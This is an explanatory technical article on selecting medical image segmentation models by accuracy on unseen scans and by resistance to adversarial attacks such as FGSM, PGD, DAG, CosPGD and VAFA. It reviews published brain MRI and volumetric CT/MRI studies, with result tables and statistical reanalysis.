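# Choosing medical image segmentation models by accuracy on unseen scans and by resistance to adversarial attack

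## What is measured: accuracy on unseen scans and performance under attack

Medical image segmentation means labelling every pixel in a medical image, or every voxel (the three-dimensional equivalent) in a 3D scan, with the structure it belongs to, such as liver, tumour, surgical instrument or background. Neural networks increasingly produce the first version of these labels in the clinic, and developers and buyers usually choose between networks by their accuracy on scans not used in training. Researchers have also measured adversarial robustness, which is how well a model maintains its performance when someone deliberately changes the input, within a set limit, to make it fail. Models with nearly equal accuracy can differ widely in robustness, so choosing by accuracy alone may mean choosing the less robust model.

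A segmentation network computes one score per class for each pixel and assigns the pixel to the class with the highest score. The result is a label map of the same size as the image, and the edge of a labelled region is the contour that clinicians work with. Malik, Saeed and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Volumetric Medical Segmentation Models*, used input blocks of 96 × 96 × 96 voxels, so the label map for each block contains 884,736 labels.

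Clinicians rely on contours to measure tumours and to guide surgery and radiotherapy. Software computes a tumour's volume from its contour, and oncologists compare volumes over time to judge whether a treatment is working. In surgical guidance, outlining an instrument in the camera image helps locate it relative to the tissue. Radiotherapy planners outline the target and nearby healthy organs, and planning software shapes the radiation dose around those outlines. If a contour leaves out part of a healthy organ, the plan does not protect that part.

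In *Time efficiency, geometric accuracy, and clinical impact of AI-assisted contouring* (2025), Søbstad, Sulen and colleagues asked 11 dosimetrists (specialists in planning radiation doses) to outline 12 organs in 20 patients with head and neck cancer, and ran a commercial model on the same scans. Contouring by hand took a median of 55 minutes per patient, compared with 17 minutes for reviewing and correcting the model's contours. The maximum dose to the brainstem differed from that of the reference contour by an average of 2.99 Gy for the model's uncorrected contours and 2.45 Gy for hand-drawn ones. The treatments were typically 66 to 68 Gy. They considered such differences acceptably low, though the spread from case to case was as large as the average.

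The time that automatic contouring saves depends on reviewers catching the bad contours. In *Predicting the impact of target volume contouring variations*, Willmann, Kamath and colleagues write that automatic contouring moves radiation oncologists from drawing contours to reviewing them. They suspect that reviewers vary considerably in how they judge the effect of a contour change on the dose. If so, human review does not catch bad contours consistently.

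### Scoring a contour

The usual accuracy measure is the Dice score, which *Catalyzing Clinical Diagnostic Pipelines Through Volumetric Medical Image Segmentation* (2021) describes as by far the most widely used. It is twice the overlap of the reference region and the predicted region, divided by the sum of their sizes:

$$\text{Dice}(X,Y)=\frac{2\,|X\cap Y|}{|X|+|Y|}$$

Here X is the set of pixels in the reference, Y is the set of pixels in the prediction, and the bars denote the number of pixels in a set. A score of 1 is perfect and 0 means no overlap. If the reference has 100 pixels, a prediction of 100 pixels that shares 80 of them scores 160/200 = 0.80, and a prediction of 60 pixels that shares 40 scores 80/160 = 0.50. A model's clean Dice is its mean score over a set of unaltered test images. Studies of ordinary photographs more often report intersection over union (IoU), the number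 of pixels in both regions divided by the number in at least one of them. The two predictions above have IoUs of 0.67 and 0.33.

Reinke, Tizabi and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation*, collected the known weaknesses of such measures. Two predictions with very different boundaries can have the same Dice score. The same error also lowers the score more for small structures. Missing 2 pixels gives 0.89 if the structure has 10 pixels and 0.999 if it has 1,000. Dice also penalizes a prediction that is too small more than one that is too large by the same amount. With a reference of 100 pixels, a prediction that falls 20 pixels short scores 0.89 and one that spills over by 20 scores 0.91, although in radiotherapy the direction of the error may matter a great deal. A mean score can hide failures, too. Eight patients at 0.95 and two at 0.20 average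 0.80, the same as ten patients at 0.80.

The reference is a human judgement. In the head and neck study, the dosimetrists' contours scored an average of 0.85 against the reference, the model's scored 0.81, and the corrected contours scored 0.86. A gap of 0.01 or 0.02 between two models is small compared with the disagreement among trained people.

The 95th-percentile Hausdorff distance (HD95) captures some of what Dice misses. It is the smallest distance, usually given in millimetres, such that at least 95% of each contour lies within that distance of the other. Lower is better. The plain Hausdorff distance uses 100% instead, so a single stray voxel can determine it. Podobnik and Vrtovec (2025) report in *MeshMetrics* that common open-source tools can give HD95 values more than 100 mm apart for the same pair of segmentations. HD95 values from different papers can therefore be safely compared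 only if both used the same software.

### Unseen scans from the same source and from elsewhere

Generalisation means performance on data not used in training, and the word covers two different tests. In a held-out test, developers set aside part of one dataset before training. *Generalizability vs. Robustness* (Paschali, Conjeti and colleagues, 2018) split a collection of brain MRI volumes this way, with 80% of the patients used for training and 20% for testing. "Generalizability" in the title refers to this kind of test. A held-out test can expose a model that has merely memorised its training scans, but it shows little about how the model would perform at a different hospital, because the test scans come from the same source as the training scans.

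An external test uses scans from another site, scanner or procedure. The head and neck study comes close to one, since a hospital ran a purchased model on its own former patients, though the study does not use the term. External scores can reflect differences in local practice as well as model error. Søbstad and colleagues attribute the large distances for the spinal cord to the fact that guidelines differ on where the brainstem ends and the cord begins.

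### Adversarial examples

Neither test involves an opponent. An adversarial example is an input with a small, deliberately computed change that makes the model err. Finding one is a constrained optimisation problem, which Halmosi, Mohos and Jelasity (2024), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation*, set out in two forms. The more common form looks for the most damage within a fixed limit:

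$$\max_{\delta}\; L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon$$

In this expression, x is the image, with intensities scaled from 0 to 1, and y is the correct label map. The model's weights are θ, and L is the loss, which grows as the prediction gets worse. The attacker chooses δ, the change to the image. The largest change to any single pixel is ‖δ‖∞, which cannot exceed the perturbation budget ε (epsilon). The altered image must also be valid, with every intensity between 0 and 1.

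In the other form, the attacker chooses a level of damage and looks for the smallest δ that causes it, such as the smallest change that makes 99% of the pixel labels wrong. The result is the budget needed to cause that much damage, whereas the first form gives the model's score at a given budget.

A common budget is 8/255, which lets each pixel in an image with 256 grey levels change by up to 8 levels, about 3% of the range. CT scans have a much wider range of intensities, so the budget applies after rescaling. If a model's input covers a window of 400 Hounsfield units (the CT density scale), 8/255 corresponds to about 12.5 units.

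The simplest attack takes one step. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced it as the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

$$x_{\text{adv}}=x+\epsilon\;\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\big)$$

The gradient ∇ₓL lists, for every pixel, how fast the loss rises as that pixel brightens. The sign function keeps only the direction, which is +1, −1, or 0 where the gradient is zero. Where the gradient is nonzero, FGSM changes the pixel by the full budget, brightening or darkening it, whichever raises the loss. The resulting image is x_adv.

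Small changes to each pixel do harm because their effects add up. If one unit in a network sums the 65,536 pixels of a 256 × 256 image, each multiplied by a weight of size 0.01, then shifting every pixel by 8/255 in the direction of its weight's sign moves the sum by about 20.6. Random shifts of the same size mostly cancel and typically move it by about 0.08. Good performance on images degraded without an attacker, such as by the corruptions in *MedFM-Robust* (2026), is therefore weak evidence of performance under attack.

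Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the step with smaller moves. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard test:

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi\Big(x^{t}+\alpha\;\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^{t},y)\big)\Big)$$

Here xᵗ is the image after t steps and α is the step size. If a pixel moves more than ε from its original value, the projection Π returns it to the edge of the allowed range. With α = 2/255 and ε = 8/255, a pixel reaches that edge after four steps in the same direction. Because PGD recomputes the gradient at each step, it can account for curvature in the loss that FGSM's single linear approximation misses.

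More steps usually mean a stronger attack. In *Erosion Attack for Adversarial Training to Enhance Semantic Segmentation Robustness*, Song, Zhou and colleagues (2026) attacked a standard segmentation model for photographs with a budget of 8/255. Its mean IoU fell from 76.23% on clean images to 8.60% after 10 steps of PGD and 5.50% after 20. A score under attack means little without the name of the attack, the budget and the number of steps. Even with those details, the score is only an upper limit on the model's accuracy under the worst allowed change, because a stronger attack may exist.

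### Many outputs and partial failure

Most of this theory was developed for classification, where a model gives each image one label that is either right or wrong. In *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026), attacks with a budget of 4/255 reduced ordinary classifiers of medical images to 0% balanced accuracy, while classifiers that had undergone adversarial training (training on adversarial examples made against the model as it learns) kept between 57% and 74%.

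Segmentation models are harder to attack because, as Croce, Singh and Hein (2023) point out in *Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models*, a single perturbation has to flip the labels of 100,000 pixels or more at once. In practice it flips some of them, so the Dice score under attack can fall anywhere between 0 and the clean score. No natural threshold separates a model that withstood the attack from one that failed. A Dice score of 0.6 might mean a contour that is too tight all round or a missing lobe, which have different consequences for a patient.

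The damage is also uneven across the image. Song and colleagues note that pixels near object boundaries and in small objects change label most easily, while large uniform areas of background stay comparatively stable. In medical use, the vulnerable pixels matter most, because the planner needs the boundary and the small object may be the tumour.

### What the attacker can reach

Computing the gradient in both formulas requires the model's weights. Whether a real attacker has them is part of the threat model, which describes what the attacker knows, wants and can change. The US standards institute NIST (2025) defines a white-box attack as one in which the attacker has full knowledge of the system. It acknowledges that this is a very strong assumption, but justifies it as a way to test the worst case.

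Attackers without the model's weights have two main routes, both called black-box attacks. In a transfer attack, they compute the adversarial example on their own model and apply it to the target, hoping that both models err in the same way. In a query attack, they submit images to the target and use the outputs to work out which changes make the segmentation worse. Dietrich and McShannon (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning-Based Thyroid Nodule Segmentation in Ultrasound*, studied black-box attacks on a medical segmentation model.

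A model's accuracy under attack depends on how much access the attacker has to it. Mądry and colleagues trained a classifier of small photographs that kept 46% accuracy under their strongest white-box attack and 64% under transfer attacks. A model that looks robust against transferred examples may therefore score well partly because the attacker lacked full access to it.

### Three ways to state robustness

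Once the attack is fixed, authors still differ in how they report its effect. Some give the Dice score that remains under attack. Others give the points lost, which is clean Dice minus Dice under attack, or the share lost, which is the points lost divided by clean Dice. With three invented models, each measure puts a different one first:

| Model | Clean Dice | Dice under attack | Points lost | Share lost |
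|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | **0.50** | 0.40 | 44% |
| B | 0.70 | 0.42 | 0.28 | **40%** |
| C | 0.60 | 0.33 | **0.27** | 45% |

Model C loses the fewest points largely because it has the lowest clean score. A model that scores 0 on clean scans would lose none. Dice under attack is the safer basis for a choice because it measures the quality of the contour the clinician would receive. The two loss measures describe how sensitive a model is to attack, and they can be interpreted only alongside the clean score.

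Papers do not always make clear which measure they are reporting. In a column headed "% Drop", Paschali and colleagues list 37.17 for a network whose Dice fell from 0.842 to 0.470. This figure is the number of points lost, in hundredths, while the share lost is 44%. Malik and colleagues report an "attack success rate" for Dice, ASR-D, which is also an average of points lost, not a rate of successful attacks.

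A hospital that can deploy only one model has at least two scores for each candidate, clean Dice and Dice under attack. If one candidate leads on both, as A does in the table, the choice is easy. But a hypothetical model D with a clean Dice of 0.86 and a Dice under attack of 0.62 would score 0.04 lower than A on clean scans and 0.12 higher under attack, which is a rank reversal. Whether D's advantage under attack outweighs its lower accuracy on clean scans depends on how likely an attack is and how much harm a bad contour would do, neither of which the scores measure.

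## Three brain MRI networks with near-equal test scores (2018)

Paschali and colleagues found that two of their brain MRI networks differed by 0.001 in Dice score on clean scans but by 0.214 in mean Dice score under adversarial attack. They proposed that developers test medical imaging models on adversarial examples as well as unseen scans before choosing between them.

### The networks and the attack

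The task was to label structures across the whole brain in MRI scans. The public dataset had 27 volumes, so the 80-20 split left about five for testing. The three networks, SegNet, U-Net and DenseNet, differ in their skip connections, which carry features from one layer directly to a later one. SegNet has none. U-Net has long-range connections, from the layers that compress the image to the layers that rebuild it at full size. DenseNet has both these and short-range connections between nearby layers. Paschali and colleagues gave the networks comparable depth and size, and trained them with the same loss and optimiser, to isolate the effect of the skip connections.

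They attacked the networks with Dense Adversary Generation (DAG), which Xie, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection*, developed on ordinary photographs. FGSM and PGD, in their usual form, push the labels away from the correct answer in any direction. DAG pushes them towards a particular wrong answer:

1. The attacker picks a set T of pixels and a wrong label y′ for each one.
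2. For every pixel n in T, the attacker computes how to change the image so that the score z of the wrong label rises and the score of the correct label y falls. The change for round m is the sum over the set:

$$r_m=\sum_{n\in T}\big[\nabla_{X_m} z_{y'_n}(X_m)-\nabla_{X_m} z_{y_n}(X_m)\big]$$

3. The attacker adds r_m to the current image X_m. Xie and colleagues first rescaled it so that no pixel moved by more than half a grey level per round.
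4. The attacker runs the network again, drops the pixels that it now labels wrongly, and repeats the process until none are left or a limit is reached, which was 200 rounds for segmentation.

Xie and colleagues used an adversarial perturbation to lower one network's mean IoU from 65.5% to 4.1%. When they shuffled the perturbation's rows and columns, the network scored 65.5% again, so the drop came from the perturbation's pattern rather than its size.

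Paschali and colleagues used three kinds of target mask, the wrong segmentation an attack tries to produce. One labelled everything as background, another gave a small random share of the pixels a randomly chosen wrong class, and the third enlarged a single structure and left the others alone. They made examples of each kind with each of the three network designs and tested every network on all of them, so each network's score under attack is the mean of nine results. They call these black-box attacks, but three of the nine results came from examples made on a network of the same design as the one being tested.

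DAG has no fixed perturbation budget. The mean squared difference between original and altered images ranged from 0.002 to 0.004. If intensities ran from 0 to 1, as the paper's formula specifies, the typical change was 4% to 6% of the range. A budget of 8/255 limits the change to any pixel to about 3%. The paper nevertheless describes the changes as imperceptible.

As a control, they added Rician noise, which is typical of MRI. They matched the noisy and adversarial images on structural similarity, a measure of how alike two images look. Both kinds scored between 0.97 and 0.99 against the originals, on a scale where 1 means identical.

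### Scores under noise and under attack

| Network | Clean Dice | Dice under noise | Mean Dice under attack | Points lost to attack | Share lost to attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SegNet | 0.842 | 0.595 | 0.470 | 0.372 | 44% |
| U-Net | 0.862 | 0.759 | 0.453 | 0.409 | 47% |
| DenseNet | 0.861 | 0.848 | 0.667 | 0.194 | 23% |

Clean Dice alone would give a developer no reason to prefer DenseNet to U-Net. Under attack, U-Net's Dice fell about twice as much as DenseNet's and ended slightly below SegNet's. The paper describes DenseNet as more robust than SegNet "by 18%" and than U-Net "by 21%". These figures are differences between entries in its "% Drop" column, which lists points lost, so they are also in points.

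The noise control shows that an attack can do far more harm than noise that leaves the scan looking equally similar to the original. U-Net lost 0.10 to noise and 0.41 to the attacks. The gap was smaller for SegNet, which lost 0.25 to noise, two-thirds of its loss under attack.

The same paper tested three skin lesion classifiers. InceptionV3 was the least accurate on clean images but lost the least accuracy under attack, falling from 71% to 64%. InceptionV4 fell from 81% to 63% and MobileNet from 80% to 56%. InceptionV3's final lead over InceptionV4 was about five images in a test set of 650. It did best under FGSM, but InceptionV4 did better under the other two methods.

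### Why equal test scores can hide different behaviour

Many different networks can do equally well on a held-out test, and their scores don't show how they handle other kinds of input. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training pipeline underspecified if it can return many models with equally strong held-out performance. When those models behave differently on other inputs, the choice between them is arbitrary.

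An epidemic forecast illustrates the problem. Early case counts determine only the growth rate, β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. The growth rate is 0.2 per day if β is 0.3 and D is 10, but also if β is 0.7 and D is 2. Both pairs of values fit the early data, but in the standard epidemic model the disease eventually infects about 94% of the population with the first pair and about half with the second.

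D'Amour and colleagues trained ten classifiers of retinal photographs that differed only in the random starting values for the last stage of training. Their accuracy varied more on images from a camera type absent from the training data than on the standard test set, and the difference was larger than chance would easily explain (p = 0.007). In their mathematical analysis of a simplified neural network, a small change to the inputs, designed to harm one trained network, could triple its error while barely affecting another network with the same test error but different random weights. A network can therefore have a serious weakness that others with the same test performance lack.

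In *Uncertain but Useful* (2025), Gonzalez-Pepe, Sivakolunthu and colleagues retrained FastSurfer, a whole-brain segmentation network, 15 times, each with a different random seed to fix the random choices in training. The resulting networks performed comparably but segmented the same brains differently.

Networks with the same score may differ in their resistance to attack because they rely on different image features. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* compares ordinary classifiers with ones restricted to "nonrobust" features, which are patterns that help classify unseen images but that tiny adversarial changes can disrupt. U-Net may have depended on such patterns more than DenseNet did, though Paschali and colleagues did not test this.

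Underspecification also makes the result from Paschali and colleagues harder to interpret. They compared three designs and trained each one once, whereas D'Amour and colleagues compared models from the same pipeline. If a new seed can change behaviour outside the test set, testing one DenseNet does not show how other DenseNets respond to attack.

### How much credit skip connections can take

Paschali and colleagues conclude that dense blocks (groups of layers with short-range connections) and skip connections improve both accuracy and robustness, but they give no error bars. Omitting them was still usual five years later. Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence intervals uncovered*, found that only one of the 221 segmentation papers at MICCAI 2023, a leading conference, reported confidence intervals for model performance.

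Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra (2025), in *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority*, offer a way to estimate the chance that the true order of two models is the reverse of the observed one. They divide the gap in mean Dice by a standard error SE and compare the result with Student's t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom:

$$SE^2=\frac{s_A^2+s_B^2-2\,r\,s_A s_B}{n}+\delta_A^2+\delta_B^2$$

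Here, s is the spread of a model's Dice scores across test images, r is the correlation between the two models' scores, and n is the number of test images. The last two terms add the variation between training runs, where δ is the spread in mean Dice across seeds. The typical values used for segmentation are 0.197 for s, 0.67 for r and 0.01 for δ.

With five test volumes, these values give a standard error of 0.073, so a lead must exceed about 0.16 for its chance of reversal to fall below 5%. Under attack, DenseNet's leads of 0.197 over SegNet and 0.214 over U-Net exceed that threshold, with reversal chances of about 3% and 2%. SegNet's lead of 0.017 over U-Net under attack has a 41% chance of reversal, and U-Net's lead of 0.020 over SegNet on clean scans has a 40% chance.

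These estimates are rough because the typical values come from unaltered images, and seeds may matter much more under attack. When D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of a photograph classifier, the standard deviation of accuracy was 0.1 percentage points on clean images and 2.4 on heavily pixelated ones. If δ under attack were 0.05, the chance that DenseNet's lead over SegNet is false would rise to about 6%. In *Random effects during training*, Åkesson, Töger and Heiberg (2024) found that even on clean images, the best seed of a segmentation model beat up to 76% of the other seeds by a statistically significant margin in a held-out test.

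The averages combine attacks of very different severity. For each target mask, the table shows SegNet's and DenseNet's Dice scores on adversarial examples made using the network's own design, and their mean scores on examples made using the other two designs.

| Target mask | SegNet, own design | SegNet, other designs | DenseNet, own design | DenseNet, other designs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything background | 0.277 | 0.291 | 0.415 | 0.564 |
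| Random wrong pixels | 0.397 | 0.451 | 0.563 | 0.735 |
| One structure enlarged | 0.669 | 0.704 | 0.814 | 0.805 |

DenseNet beat SegNet in all nine combinations, so its lead is not a result of averaging. However, the nine results come from the same few patients and the same trained networks, so they are not nine independent confirmations.

Part of DenseNet's lead may also reflect which networks the adversarial examples were made on. Xie and colleagues found that perturbations transfer well mainly between networks of similar architecture. Examples made on one network cut the mean IoU of a network of the same design, trained on more images, from 67.1% to 16.4%, but cut that of a network with a different backbone only from 76.1% to 74.0%. A design unlike the other two in the comparison therefore faces weaker attacks. DenseNet led SegNet by 0.22 on examples from other designs and by 0.15 on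 examples from each network's own design, just short of the 0.16 needed.

The evidence that skip connections in general protect against attack is even weaker. If long-range connections did, U-Net should have clearly beaten SegNet under attack, but it did not. They may have helped against noise, where U-Net led SegNet by 0.16. DenseNet's short-range connections could still protect against attack, but the study tested them in only one trained network.

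Later studies that varied the skip connections had mixed results. In *Rethinking U-net Skip Connections for Biomedical Image Segmentation*, Wilm, Ammeling and colleagues (2024) removed a U-Net's skip connections one level at a time. The network did best without the uppermost connection, on images from both the training scanner and other scanners, but the full U-Net still beat a version with no skip connections. They did not test attacks. In *Skip Connections Matter*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2020) found that, on photographs, networks with more skip connections yield adversarial examples that transfer better to other models. Neither result contradicts DenseNet's score, but together they make it unreliable to choose a model by assuming that more skip connections bring more robustness, and later comparisons of architectures need to be judged by their own results.

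### Attacks as a cheap diagnostic test

Paschali and colleagues also argue that adversarial examples are practical because they reuse the scans and labels a developer already has, whereas an annotated test set diverse enough to include rare and difficult cases is expensive. Contouring by hand took nearly an hour per patient in the head and neck study, while generating examples with DAG needs only computing time.

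They acknowledge that such examples may not occur in naturally acquired data, but argue that examples designed to make a model fail test its limits better than random noise, which cannot imitate outliers and ambiguous cases. This would justify replacing a diverse test set only if models that resist attack also did better on difficult natural scans.

Evidence from photograph classifiers is against this. *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning* (2022) found that accuracy under attack added little or nothing to clean accuracy in predicting performance on data from new sources. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) accounted for clean accuracy, then correlated robustness to artificial changes, including attacks, with robustness to natural changes of dataset. The eight correlations ranged from −0.26 to 0.61, and most were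 weak. Medical segmentation could be different, but Paschali and colleagues had no scans from another hospital or scanner to check this.

Artificial tests can predict real performance better when they imitate a specific natural change. *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models* (2026) simulated how mammograms would look if taken on a different scanner. In 96% of model and scanner combinations, the simulations correctly predicted whether performance would rise or fall on real images from that scanner, though they underestimated the size of the change. Conventional stress tests suggested that performance would barely drop. A developer worried about a new scanner would learn more from such a simulation, or from a few dozen annotated scans from the new site, than from DAG.

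Attacks remain useful for finding differences in adversarial robustness itself, regardless of how likely a real attack in a hospital is. A few scans can be enough to show these differences because attacks have large effects. DenseNet led U-Net by 0.21 under attack but by only 0.09 with Rician noise, which is too small a lead to trust with five test volumes.

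## Six volumetric models on four datasets: when the best on clean scans is the worst under attack

The brain MRI networks differed under attack, although two of them were equal on clean scans. Malik and colleagues found a sharper conflict between accuracy on clean scans and resistance to attack when they attacked six volumetric models, which segment 3D scans directly. On a set of abdominal CT scans, the model with the highest clean Dice had the lowest under PGD.

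### The models and datasets

The six models use three kinds of network design. UNet and SegResNet are convolutional networks, which compute each feature from a small neighbourhood of voxels and apply the same learned filters across the whole scan. UNETR and SwinUNETR are transformers, which use attention to weigh information from distant parts of the scan, although both also contain convolutional layers. UMamba-B and UMamba-E combine convolution with Mamba, which processes the image as a sequence and keeps a running summary. This takes less computation than attention on large inputs.

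Malik and colleagues trained every model from scratch on each of four datasets, then attacked it on held-out scans from the same dataset.

| Dataset | Scans | Labelled structures | Medical centres |
|---|---|---|---|
| BTCV | 30 abdominal CT | 13 organs | 1 |
| ACDC | 150 heart MRI | 3 parts of the heart | 1 |
| Hecktor | 524 head and neck CT/PET | Primary and nodal tumours | 7 |
| AbdomenCT-1k | 1,112 abdominal CT | Liver, kidney, spleen, pancreas | 12 |

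### Four attacks, two of them designed for segmentation

They used FGSM and 20 steps of PGD with a budget of 8/255, and added two attacks that take account of how segmentation works.

CosPGD, which Agnihotri, Jung and Keuper proposed in 2023, addresses an inefficiency in PGD. A pixel that the model already labels wrongly can keep adding to the loss as the model grows more confident in the wrong label, although this does no further harm to the contour. CosPGD therefore multiplies the loss at each pixel n by a weight:

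$$w_n=\frac{p_n\cdot y_n}{\|p_n\|\,\|y_n\|}$$

Here p lists the model's probabilities for the classes, and y is the correct answer, with 1 for the right class and 0 for the others. The weight is the cosine of the angle between p and y. If the model gives the right class a probability of 0.9 and two wrong classes 0.05 each, the weight is 0.997. Once the attack has flipped the pixel, so that a wrong class has 0.9 and the right one 0.05, the weight falls to 0.055. The attack therefore concentrates on pixels that the model still classifies correctly. Malik and colleagues adapted the method from 2D images to 3D scans.

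The Volumetric Adversarial Frequency Attack (VAFA) comes from Hanif, Naseer and colleagues (2023), in *Frequency Domain Adversarial Training for Robust Volumetric Medical Segmentation*. It removes information from the scan instead of adding a pattern to it:

1. The attacker divides the scan into cubes, 32 voxels wide in the study of six models. A discrete cosine transform rewrites each cube as a sum of wave patterns, from coarse to fine, with a coefficient c for the strength of each pattern.
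2. The attacker divides each coefficient by an entry q in a table, rounds the result to a whole number and multiplies it by q again. If q is 20, a coefficient of 9 becomes 0 and a coefficient of 47 becomes 40.
3. The attacker converts the coefficients back into an image, runs the model on it and adjusts the table entries to raise the segmentation loss, with a penalty for making the image look different from the original.
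4. The attacker repeats the process, keeping every entry between 1 and a maximum, which Malik and colleagues set at 30.

In effect, the attacker compresses the scan and chooses which details to discard. The attack did far more damage with larger cubes when Hanif and colleagues tested it on a UNETR with a clean Dice of 74.3 (all Dice scores in this section are in hundredths). VAFA lowered the score to 63.5 with cubes 4 voxels wide and to 32.4 with cubes 32 voxels wide.

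VAFA has no limit on the change to a single voxel, so its budget is not comparable with 8/255. Malik and colleagues instead compared the attacks on perceptual similarity and found that VAFA images generally stayed closer to the originals than images from the pixel attacks, except on ACDC. As a control, they added random noise, which lowered the models' scores by an average of 0.7 to 2.3 points, depending on the dataset.

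### Ranking the six models both ways on BTCV

In the table, d is the difference between a model's two ranks.

| Model | Clean Dice | Points lost to PGD | Dice under PGD | Clean rank | Rank under PGD | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SegResNet | 80.84 | 60.73 | 20.11 | 1 | 6 | 25 |
| UMamba-B | 78.37 | 48.29 | 30.08 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| SwinUNETR | 78.07 | 23.98 | 54.09 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| UMamba-E | 77.06 | 47.55 | 29.51 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
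| UNet | 75.72 | 43.66 | 32.06 | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| UNETR | 72.53 | 24.52 | 48.01 | 6 | 2 | 16 |

The main results list SwinUNETR's loss as 23.08, but the transfer results give 23.98, which matches the remaining Dice of 54.09 in Malik and colleagues' appendix. The ranking is the same with either figure.

SegResNet goes from first to last. SwinUNETR, which scored 2.77 points lower on clean scans, keeps 34 points more under attack. Spearman's rank correlation summarises how far two rankings agree, from +1 for the same order to −1 for exactly the opposite order. With n models and no ties, it is:

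$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}=1-\frac{6\times 54}{6\times 35}\approx-0.54$$

Six models are too few for this correlation to provide much evidence. If the two rankings were unrelated, about 15% of the 720 possible orders would still give a value of −0.54 or lower. With six models, a correlation has to reach about 0.89 in either direction to pass the usual two-sided 5% test.

The gap between SegResNet and SwinUNETR is better supported than the correlation. Hanif and colleagues tested on 12 of the same 30 scans. With a test set of that size and the same typical values as before, the standard error from Sanchez and colleagues is about 4.8 points. SegResNet's lead on clean scans would then have a 29% chance of being false. SwinUNETR's lead under attack would have only about a 0.1% chance of being false, even if the spread between training runs were five times its typical value. The ranking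 on BTCV is therefore uncertain mainly for clean scans.

The reversal is weaker at a smaller attack budget. At 4/255, SwinUNETR still ranks first with 66.37 and SegResNet last with 49.49, but the correlation between the two rankings is only −0.31. The distance between contours (HD95) shows a similar pattern at 8/255, rising from 8 to 100 for SegResNet and from 10 to 64 for SwinUNETR. UNETR has the lowest HD95, at 54, and UMamba-E's is slightly higher than SegResNet's.

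### Similar correlations on the other datasets, with different meanings

The same calculation gives −0.54 on ACDC, −0.49 on Hecktor and −0.60 on AbdomenCT-1k. Each cell below shows clean Dice followed by Dice under PGD.

| Model | ACDC | Hecktor | AbdomenCT-1k |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNet | 85.52 → 21.42 | 73.91 → 34.07 | 76.79 → 29.14 |
| SegResNet | 89.65 → 20.42 | 74.73 → 33.02 | 80.89 → 17.42 |
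| UNETR | 76.37 → 22.31 | 72.36 → 34.93 | 71.35 → 44.83 |
| SwinUNETR | 84.19 → 21.69 | 71.61 → 34.12 | 79.33 → 46.95 |
| UMamba-B | 88.22 → 24.95 | 73.49 → 34.31 | 81.08 → 18.20 |
| UMamba-E | 80.91 → 25.01 | 72.19 → 34.29 | 78.05 → 23.59 |

AbdomenCT-1k repeats the BTCV pattern. UMamba-B and SegResNet lead on clean scans and finish fifth and sixth under attack, almost 30 points behind SwinUNETR.

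On ACDC and Hecktor, the reversal is little help in choosing a model, because all six models score so similarly under PGD, at 20 to 25 on ACDC and 33 to 35 on Hecktor. These may even be the scores of models that found none of the labelled structures. Hanif and colleagues, four of whom also worked on the six-model study, count the background as a class when they average Dice. If the later study did the same, a model that labelled everything as background would score about 25 on ACDC, which has three heart structures plus background, and about 33 on Hecktor, which has two tumour classes plus background. The order of the models under attack would then not reflect the quality of their contours, because there would be hardly any contours left.

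SegResNet finishes last under attack on all four datasets. If the order were random on each dataset, the chance that some model would finish last on all four would be 1 in 216. However, SegResNet trails the next-worst model by only about 1 point or less on three of the datasets, and by 9.4 points on BTCV.

### The reversal appears under some attacks and not others

Ranking the models by Dice under each attack gives the following correlations with the clean ranking.

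| Dataset | FGSM | PGD | CosPGD | VAFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BTCV | +0.89 | −0.54 | −0.66 | −0.26 |
| ACDC | +0.89 | −0.54 | −0.31 | +0.71 |
| Hecktor | +0.26 | −0.49 | −0.26 | +0.14 |
| AbdomenCT-1k | +0.77 | −0.60 | −0.60 | −0.37 |

Under FGSM, the models that are best on clean scans also tend to be best under attack. SegResNet scores 59.97 on BTCV, the highest of the six. A developer who tested only with FGSM would conclude that accuracy and robustness go together, but 20 steps of PGD with the same perturbation limit would suggest the opposite. PGD is the better guide because it does more damage within that limit.

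CosPGD gives almost the same results as PGD. The average loss across the six models differs between the two attacks by less than 1 point on every dataset, and SegResNet ranks last under both throughout.

SwinUNETR's resistance to PGD does not carry over to VAFA, which alters frequencies. VAFA lowers the models' scores by an average of 56 points on BTCV, compared with 41 for PGD, and by 59 on AbdomenCT-1k, compared with 48. Under VAFA, all six models score between 16 and 27 on BTCV, so the large advantage SwinUNETR has under PGD mostly disappears. On ACDC, where VAFA does only about half as much damage as PGD, SegResNet scores highest.

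### Attacks computed on a different model

All the results so far assume a white-box attacker. Malik and colleagues also tested adversarial examples made on each model against the other five. The table shows the average number of points those five lost, ordered from the least to the most effective source model.

| Dataset | FGSM | PGD | VAFA |
|---|---|---|---|
| BTCV | 3.4–6.5 | 1.3–4.4 | 31.6–47.7 |
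| ACDC | 3.7–7.8 | 1.6–6.1 | 22.9–27.8 |
| Hecktor | 11.6–16.1 | 4.8–15.9 | 6.4–9.9 |
| AbdomenCT-1k | 6.4–9.1 | 2.9–6.1 | 41.9–50.2 |

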